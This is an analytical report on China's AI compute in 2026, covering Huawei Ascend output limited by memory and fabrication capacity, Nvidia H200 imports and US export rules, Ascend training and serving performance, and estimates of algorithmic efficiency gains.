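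In the optimistic case for memory, SMIC's capacity could limit chip production by 2030. At the 950's speed per square millimetre, one wafer provides about 13 H100-equivalents. The denser N+5 process could raise that to about 18.5 if yields stayed the same. Huawei would then need 54,000 to 81,000 wafers a month to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. The higher figure would take all of SMIC's projected advanced capacity for 2027. SMIC will probably have expanded by 2030, and Huawei is building its own factories. But if new controls stopped both companies from buying lithography machines, more memory might not lead to many more chips.

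Several of the 2025 estimates are now out of date. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory such as LPDDR was unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei seems to have found a use for it in the 950PR, which accounts for half of the 1.5 million Ascends now expected. Patel and colleagues also forecast that CXMT's total memory capacity would be 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, which looks low because tripling its present capacity would give about a million.

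Their estimate for Chinese HBM has held up better. They thought CXMT could supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to the 240,000 in the newer model. The agreement is partly luck, because they were counting 910Cs, which need eight HBM stacks each, while a 950DT needs four.

### Competition among Chinese chip designers

Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's output falls each year because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren compete for the same scarce HBM. If that share were 50% in 2028 instead of 65%, Huawei would make about 20% fewer chips, but its rivals would make more, so China's total would change little. Counting all the HBM from CXMT and XMC, whichever company uses it, raises the estimate of China's output in 2028 to about 1.5% of Nvidia's, if the other designers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does.

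The shortage is already raising prices. In September Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the expected price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts.

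At Huawei's new price of $37,000, the 950DT offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which made the two chips equal on that measure. But Chinese customers can't legally buy a B300 at that price, so Huawei's main competition in China is whatever Nvidia hardware the US and Chinese governments both allow.

### Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong

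The most important of these chips is the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and 141 GB of HBM. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies in 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong so far (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

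By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Analysts cited by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington's licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

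In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy H200s for training but should run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. Total approvals would reportedly be limited, perhaps to fewer than 200,000 chips.

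Nvidia stopped shipping the chips later that month. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter and had no plans to sell more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Those sales look too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. If they covered every chip in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Few chips had arrived before July, so earlier sales can't explain the difference. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

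If the figure is right, the Hong Kong stockpile has as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, or about two-thirds as much as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. It also contains about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, 3.7 times as much as the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM. Importing finished Nvidia chips is therefore also a way around the HBM shortage.

At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's grey market, about three times its price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, or about three times the price of a 950DT card, for twice the FP8 speed and about 20% more bandwidth. The server price includes other parts, but the difference suggests that Chinese companies will pay extra for Nvidia's software or for chips they can get immediately.

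ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, for more than $35 billion. The order is for twice as many cards as the number of Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI notes that the related RTX Pro 6000 closely resembles the 950PR, Huawei's best-selling AI chip, so the RTX Pro 5500 could compete directly with it.

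### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips remotely, in another country's data centre, without importing them. The United States restricted this too, with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirms McGuire's account of the rule.

The rule restricts rentals but does not ban them outright. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

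"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. With that many chips, a company would need about five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's 2024 model, V3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, while those that don't are apparently counted separately. A Chinese company might therefore serve its foreign users from many small sites, although it could not easily train a large model that way.

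Suppliers now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company. The Commerce Department chose those countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted, so the requirement should make smuggling harder.

The rule could also conflict with Beijing's policy on the H200. Beijing has let Chinese companies import only small numbers of the chip, so foreign data centres are the obvious place for the rest of their allowances. Those centres may now need a further American licence. How much access Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences Washington grants. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Washington could still change it.

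### Whether imports would delay Chinese chips

Some people argue that selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei. A company that can get H200s has less reason to adapt its models to Ascend chips, so Huawei sells fewer chips and learns less from its customers. Epoch AI argues that export controls help Huawei by pushing more work onto Ascend chips, which exposes weaknesses that Huawei can then fix. Beijing seems to agree, since it holds back Nvidia chips that Chinese companies want. Investors also seem to agree, since shares in Chinese chip companies rose sharply after the November restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

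The argument is weak while memory is scarce. Huawei can't fill its existing orders, so an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Imports could still lower Huawei's prices and leave it less money for research, and they would give engineers a reason to stay with Nvidia's software. These effects would matter more around 2028, when Chinese memory makers should be producing enough for Huawei to make more chips and need more customers.

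The case against selling the chips is that they would strengthen Chinese AI immediately. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about seven months of Huawei's projected 2028 output from Chinese HBM. If importing them delayed Huawei by less than seven months, China would still have more computing power at the end of 2028 than without them. It would also get the added computing power two years earlier, from chips that work well for training.

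Beijing's policy tries to help both China's AI developers and its chipmakers. It lets in a limited number of H200s for training while reserving for Chinese chips the larger and steadier business of running models. If 200,000 H200s entered on those terms, they would provide slightly more computing power than all the 950DTs Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and Huawei would probably lose few sales. Washington would then have helped China's AI developers without doing much to slow its chipmakers.

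## How Chinese chips perform in training and serving models

How much of a chip's peak speed users get depends on the network that joins the chips and the software that runs them, and Huawei hopes to use both to make up for its weaker chips. By December 2026, Ascend chips were serving a DeepSeek model to large numbers of users. There is much less evidence that they can train a leading model from scratch, and most of it comes from companies describing their own work.

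### How Huawei joins its chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks in a non-blocking network, meaning that all of them can send data at full speed at the same time. Nvidia's NVL72 does the same for 72 chips in one rack. According to Epoch AI, each Nvidia chip can send 0.9 TB/s within the rack but only 0.1 TB/s beyond it, while each 910C can send 0.4 TB/s anywhere in the system. A job that needs 100 or 300 chips constantly exchanging data might run better on Huawei's network.

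Copper cables can't carry such fast signals very far, so Huawei connects the racks with optical fibre. This requires optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 14 transceivers for each chip, or almost 5,400 in the whole system. They use electricity, and a system with thousands of them breaks down more often than a single copper-wired rack.

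The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, is too large for a non-blocking network. Suppose half the chips in a system send data to the other half. For every chip to keep its full speed, the middle of the network has to carry

$$B = \frac{N}{2} \times b,$$

where N is the number of chips and b is the speed at which each can send. That comes to 32 TB/s for the NVL72, 77 TB/s for CloudMatrix and 4,096 TB/s for the SuperPoD, whose chips can each send 1 TB/s. Each switch has a limited number of ports, so a network of that capacity would need several layers of switches and a huge number of optical parts.

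Huawei connects its chips in a hierarchy instead. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight groups. Chips in the same rack have short, fast connections, while data for a distant group crosses links shared with many other chips. The 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and much less may reach its destination when those links are busy.

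Failures also become more frequent as a system grows. If each chip and its connections failed once every five years on average, something would fail every 25 days in an NVL72, every five days in a CloudMatrix and every five hours in a SuperPoD. A long training job has to recover from each failure, usually by restarting from a saved copy.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large systems

Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from a large system. They contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, for example, has 718 billion parameters and 256 experts, and uses eight of the experts for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 718 GB. If it is split across eight 910Cs, each chip holds 90 GB, which takes 28 milliseconds to read at 3.2 TB/s. If it is split across 384, each chip holds less than 2 GB, which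 takes 0.6 milliseconds.

Real systems gain less than this, because every chip also holds non-expert parts of the model and has to wait for the other chips. But spreading the experts across chips still helps slow chips generate text faster, and it frees memory for more users' KV caches.

The drawback is that each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Huawei claims that 96% of these messages are only two bytes long. If so, link bandwidth matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive many small messages, which makes the SuperPoD's weaker long-distance links less of a problem.

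A measurement on CloudMatrix partly supports this. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports how the chips spent their time while training a large DeepSeek model. Before any tuning, communication took 52% of the time, but traffic between experts took only 8%. Most of the remaining communication time went to combining results from chips that had split a calculation and to passing data from one stage of the model to the next. So the network handled expert traffic well, but the chips still lost much of their time to other communication.

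### More speed for much more electricity

These are the peak figures for CloudMatrix and the Nvidia system it competed with in 2025, obtained by multiplying each chip's specifications by the number of chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak speed, FP16 | 289 PFLOPS | 162 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed, FP4 | no native support | about 648 PFLOPS |
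| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's system in FP16 and has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. But for a model that works well in FP4, Nvidia's system is more than twice as fast as CloudMatrix is in FP16.

Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that CloudMatrix uses 2.6 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same work. It is also 1.8 times as fast, so its total electricity use must be four to five times as high. Its chips alone use three to four times as much as Nvidia's, and the optical network probably accounts for much of the rest.

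The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. A 910C uses about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment. Running it all year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost just under $1,000, while Huawei's newest card sells for about $37,000.

Getting a large enough grid connection is harder than paying for the electricity, and China has an advantage there. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis described an 800-megawatt wind-powered data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia, with 120 megawatts built within a year. That campus could power about 570,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, more than the 430,000 Huawei will probably make in 2026. If all 1.5 million of that year's Ascend chips used as much power as a 910C, they would need about 2.1 gigawatts, or fewer than three such campuses.

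China's electricity supply therefore makes inefficient chips tolerable, as Jensen Huang argues. China is short of chips for now, but if Huawei could make ten times as many, power could limit how many China could run.

### What CANN lacks

AI programs run on a chip through kernels, small pieces of code that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supply libraries of kernels and tools for writing more. A badly written kernel can waste most of a chip's computing capacity. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the main matrix kernels kept the chip's matrix units busy about 85% to 95% of the time. The slowest kernel, which helps select the earlier text that DeepSeek's model uses, spent most of its time moving data and used the chip's vector units for arithmetic less than 10% of the time.

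CANN has fewer ready-made kernels than CUDA, and weaker tools for filling the gaps. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, explains that software on Nvidia chips can often build a fast kernel for an unusual operation while the program runs. The Ascend software for serving models has no equivalent, so when its library does not cover an operation, the chip falls back to a slower mode that runs each step separately.

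Much of the popular software built on CUDA also does not run on Ascend. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists as examples Megatron-LM, a standard program for training large models, and FlashAttention, a widely used set of fast kernels. The Huawei team had to build its own training software, and it rewrote convolution, a common operation, as matrix multiplication because CANN's version was slow.

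Writing new Ascend kernels is hard too. Programmers have to plan in detail how data moves between the chip's memories and write matching code for the host computer. Both programmers and AI models that write code also have far fewer public examples to learn from.

AI agents might still shrink CUDA's lead by doing this work quickly. The Shenzhen team built an agent that made 14 kernels twice as fast on average, and one of them almost 12 times as fast. But it sped up the difficult attention kernels by only 9% to 24%. The large gains came mostly from code that was very inefficient to begin with.

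New models also cause problems on other companies' chips. SemiAnalysis found in June 2026 that Nvidia's own serving software did not work well with DeepSeek's V4, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the code itself. AMD's software had problems too. Huawei, by contrast, had demonstrated V4 on its chips the day the model came out. Chinese customers also seem happier with the newest Ascend chips. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report that technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely because it is more compatible with CUDA and responds faster.

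### Serving models on Ascend

The most detailed independent account of using Ascend chips is a July 2026 study by Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One version graded 20 other models' answers to tens of thousands of questions. The other, which had an added vision system, answered questions about images.

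Neither version worked at first. Yu had to make 12 changes to the Ascend plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Some faults appeared only after the system had started normally and begun handling real requests. One corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, so an operator might not notice it. To get correct answers, Yu also turned off several features that make serving faster.

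The service then crashed occasionally under heavy use, with errors from inside Huawei's kernels that Yu could not trace. A monitoring program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Speed was disappointing too. The grading service's total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed, and total throughput fell. If each stream carried one request at a time, so few requests shared each read of the parameters that the arithmetic units must have been idle almost all the time.

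Both versions eventually worked, and the vision model scored as well as it had on its original software. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that engineering time costs more than the chips. The study is good evidence of the work a small team would face. Its evidence on how fast an Ascend can be is weak, because it covers one server, one version of the software and two unusually difficult models, and Yu did not run the same jobs on Nvidia chips.

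Three months later, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of six of its software packages, including its tools for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between a model's experts.

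Shan and Patel also tested a 950PR directly. They timed each core's data fetches and used the differences to work out the chip's layout. The card had 28 matrix cores, each paired with two vector cores, split across two dies. Fetches took about 134 nanoseconds when few cores were active and 182 when all 56 vector cores were. Knowing how the chip is built helps programmers, but these tests did not measure how fast it runs a model.

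They also found that Huawei makes several versions of the 950, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, because only some chips meet the intended specification. Some buyers will therefore get chips that are slower than the headline figures.

The two verdicts differ partly because Yu used older chips and software from before DeepSeek's release. Yu also had to use the standard plug-in, whereas DeepSeek employs people who can write their own kernels, and Huawei has a strong incentive to help them. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA but thinks work by companies like DeepSeek could close the gap.

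DeepSeek's experience in 2026 shows how quickly serving can improve. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that it could serve only limited traffic until Huawei shipped its 950PR systems in large numbers later in the year. On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its code for serving V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes this as production code, so other companies can now start from software that already works at scale.

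DeepSeek also published figures for two hours of that day's traffic. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input and the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds. Prompts that long often come from AI agents, which send the same history repeatedly, so DeepSeek had probably already processed and stored much of that input.

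Each card brought in about 118 yuan ($17) an hour. At that rate, a 950DT would earn back its price of 250,000 yuan in about 88 days, ignoring other costs. The income figure comes from two hours chosen by the company, which may not be typical. But even a third of that income would make the chip a good purchase for serving, however Nvidia's chips perform.

A week later MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made the boldest claim about serving speed. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports the company's claim that M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300. This does not show that the chips are equal, because the models are different. MiniMax designed M4 to need less fast memory, partly by moving the KV cache to ordinary solid-state drives. M4 would probably run faster on a GB300, because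 generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth and the GB300 has twice as much as the 950DT.

### The record in training

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which can keep thousands of chips busy for months. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or do particular tasks, usually with far less data. Success in post-training is therefore only limited evidence that the same chips could handle pre-training.

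| Date | Model | Stage | Chinese chips used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | all stages | about 6,000 Ascends | company paper |
| 2025 | DeepSeek's R2 | training, abandoned | Ascends | press reports |
| September 2025 | Huawei's MindVL | adding vision to existing models | Ascends | company paper |
| January 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-Image | all stages | Ascends | company claim |
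| 2026 | a trillion-parameter model from Meituan | training | 50,000 domestic chips | company claim |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | post-training by other groups | at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | local government post, then a paper |
| 2027 | DeepSeek's V5 | training, planned | Ascend 950s | press report |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, contains the best published evidence on pre-training. The team reached 30% utilisation, up from 18.9% in an earlier set-up with 4,000 chips. The system processed 1.46 million tokens a second, fast enough to get through 10 trillion in 79 days. Huawei said the finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. A companion paper on a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), reports raising utilisation by 35% relative to its starting point.

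DeepSeek's V3, which trained on Nvidia's H800s, makes a useful comparison. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can do about 0.99 PFLOPS in FP16, so its utilisation was roughly

$$\frac{6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})}{(2.788 \times 10^{6} \times 3600) \times (0.99 \times 10^{15})} \approx 33\%.$$

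Huawei's 30% utilisation is close to DeepSeek V3's when both are measured against FP16 peak, though V3 did much of its arithmetic in FP8 and used only about 17% of the H800's FP8 peak. Good engineers can apparently get about the same share of FP16 peak from an Ascend as from an Nvidia chip. But the work done per chip still differs a lot. If Huawei used the 910B, which is roughly half as fast as the 910C, each chip did about a third as much arithmetic as one of DeepSeek's H800s.

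Huawei's Pangu team also fitted the model to the chips by simulating about 10,000 possible designs and choosing one that ran well on Ascend. Outside developers usually want to train their own designs, and that seems to have been much harder. According to reports in 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Neither company has explained in detail what went wrong, but the episode is strong evidence that training on Ascend was difficult, because few teams are better at this kind of work.

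Several later claims about training on Chinese chips are weaker than they sound. Huawei describes MindVL as trained "end-to-end" on Ascend chips, but Chen and colleagues built it on existing language models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The larger version was trained on 106 billion new tokens, less than 1% of V3's total. Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware, but that model generates images and is far smaller than a leading language model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) noted that some Chinese models were starting to be trained on domestic chips, though running finished models on them was more common.

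Meituan, best known for food delivery, has made the largest claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether it really could have. The cluster would have had enough computing power. If each chip were as fast as a 910C and ran at 30% utilisation, the cluster could repeat V3's whole training run in less than four days. The difficult part is keeping 50,000 chips working together, and Meituan's claim includes no figures for failures or utilisation, so it is hard to tell how well the company managed this.

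### Post-training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model

The June 2026 result is better documented. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports a post in which the Shenzhen government said that Huawei and three research institutions had post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on at least 1,000 910C chips. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which takes much more memory and communication between chips than updating a small part of the model.

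*SLAI T-Rex*, released the following month by one of the institutions, gives the technical details of what is probably the same project. Utilisation was only 11.67% with the publicly available software. The team raised it to 34.22% by dividing the work differently among the chips, moving some data to the host computers' memory and rewriting slow kernels. Without these changes, the same job would have needed nearly three times as many chips.

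Memory was a constant difficulty. The team lists 64 GB per chip and used up to 55 GB of it, which ruled out a scheduling method that DeepSeek developed. A full 910C package has 128 GB, so the team seems to count each of the package's two dies as a chip. If the Shenzhen government counted the same way, its 1,000 chips were about 500 packages.

The paper's test of long-term stability was small. It used the smaller V4 Flash on 128 chips and ran for 800 steps without an error, covering about 840 million tokens. V3's pre-training used almost 18,000 times as many tokens. The project shows that Ascend chips can update a very large model efficiently, but not whether thousands of them can run together for months.

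### What a successful V5 run would show

DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The two companies have become much closer since the failure with R2. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek now helps Huawei design future chips, so later hardware may eliminate some of the problems DeepSeek meets in software.

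If DeepSeek pre-trains V5 from scratch on Ascends and the model competes with the best Chinese models, that would remove the strongest evidence against training on Huawei's chips. It would show that the network, kernels and failure recovery all work at scale for a model Huawei did not design. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 160,000 chips would have a failure about every 16 minutes, so even finishing the run would be an achievement. Other Chinese developers could then do the same, especially if DeepSeek published its training code as it did with DeepInfer.

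DeepSeek could train a good V5 on Ascend chips by using several times as many chips, more electricity and a great deal of its engineers' time, so a good V5 would not show that an Ascend matches an Nvidia chip. It also would not show that China can make enough chips for everyone else to do the same. Even if Ascends are the "main" training hardware, DeepSeek could still use Nvidia chips for important supporting work, such as testing new designs on small models or generating training data.

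DeepSeek could settle much of this by publishing the number of chips, the total chip-hours, the utilisation and how often the run stopped. Without those figures, a successful run would show that the chips can train a leading model, but not how efficiently. A delay or a return to Nvidia would also be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek might have been unable to get enough 950DTs in time.

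## How far better algorithms can make up for less computing power

A Chinese developer that can't get faster chips can try to use methods that need less computation. DeepSeek has explained how it does this in more detail than most companies. Estimates of the industry-wide savings from better methods range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. At those rates, a few years of progress would make up for even a very large shortage of chips, but the leader's methods would improve during those years too.

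### Where DeepSeek saves computation

DeepSeek's V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A "dense" model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 18 times as much arithmetic. But it would probably also perform better, so the fair comparison is between models of equal quality. On that basis, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving from mixture-of-experts designs at about twofold, a figure taken from earlier studies. All 671 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, so the design saves arithmetic but not HBM.

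Compressing the KV cache saves HBM. DeepSeek's models store a compressed summary in the cache instead of full results for every token, and reconstruct what they need. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the KV cache by up to 93.3%, so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as many users' conversations.

Even a compressed cache takes a long time to read when the text is long. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, therefore uses sparse attention. A small scoring network scans the earlier text and picks out 2,048 tokens, and the main attention step reads only those, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The scoring network still has to process all the earlier text, so the overall saving is much smaller than 98.4%.

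Doing much of V3's training arithmetic in FP8 also saved memory and time. Unlike the other methods, this one works well only on chips with native FP8 support, which Huawei's 910C lacks.

| Method | What it reduces | Largest saving | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | arithmetic per token | 18-fold at equal size, about twofold at equal quality | every parameter stays in memory |
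| Compressed attention memory | KV cache | about 15-fold | parameters take up as much space as before |
| Sparse attention | attention work on long texts | about 60-fold in the main step | little help with short texts |
| FP8 arithmetic | memory and time per operation | twofold | needs a suitable chip |

These savings apply to different parts of the work, so multiplying them would greatly exaggerate the total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks V3 against standard formulas for how much computation a model of a given size needs. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.788 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was efficient, but it followed the usual relationship between size, data and computing power.

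### What V3's quoted cost leaves out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers only the rent for the final run's chip-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Pre-training ran on 2,048 H800s for just under two months.

The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries, and the cost of owning a cluster. If an H800 cost $30,000, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, or 11 times the quoted figure. The earlier experiments probably cost even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

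The figure also leaves out the training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) nevertheless gives R1's cost as under $6 million and compares this with a forecast that leading training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It concludes that large-scale pre-training no longer protects a company from competitors. But the comparison is between one past run and a forecast for much larger future ones. Epoch AI compares R1 with OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

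Post-training also uses more computing power than it did. It took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, but in its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the amount used for pre-training.

### How fast methods improve

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used a standard formula for a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text:

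$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. In this formula, loss falls as models and datasets grow. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, then found the yearly increase that best fitted the results. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Growth in computing power contributed even more to progress over the same period.

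The method assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms in a given year. But developers with more chips may also have better algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a criticism that, for this reason, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later measured progress using benchmarks instead of loss. It put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then compared small and large models from the same family, built with the same methods, to see how much capability extra computing power adds, and used this to estimate how much of the yearly improvement came from better methods. Its central estimate is that a year of better methods has the same effect as a sixfold increase in computing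 power, but the results from the three model families it used range from 1 to 50 times.

Experiments give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) retrained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 300,000 times fewer than V3, and Patel and Han warn that small models benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered data. They also left out post-training, and many newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible.

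The relevant measure for serving models is how much computation a finished model needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and allows for cheaper hardware. Pooling it with three estimates for training gives 2.5-fold a year.

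| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 | – |
| Tadepalli | four earlier estimates, pooled | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss of 231 models | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
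| Epoch AI | best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The studies use different definitions, so a narrower range isn't necessarily a better estimate. Most of them also give little weight to post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. A threefold gain per year is a reasonable figure for illustration, but the true rate could easily be twice or half as fast.

### Some methods help large developers more

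Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important new method, the transformer, saved a larger share of computation at larger scales, a difference these yearly rates don't show. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving.

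Most other methods they tested saved about the same share of computing power at every size, and together reduced the amount needed by less than tenfold. They estimate that methods became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. A developer working at a very small scale might have gained only about 20-fold.

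A future method of this kind could widen the gap between two developers who both adopt it. If its saving grows with the cube root of the computing power used, a developer with 25 times less computing power gets a saving 2.9 times smaller. The gap between their models' capabilities is then as wide as a 73-fold difference in computing power would have produced under the old method. Such methods are also hard to discover without many chips, because they look unremarkable in small tests.

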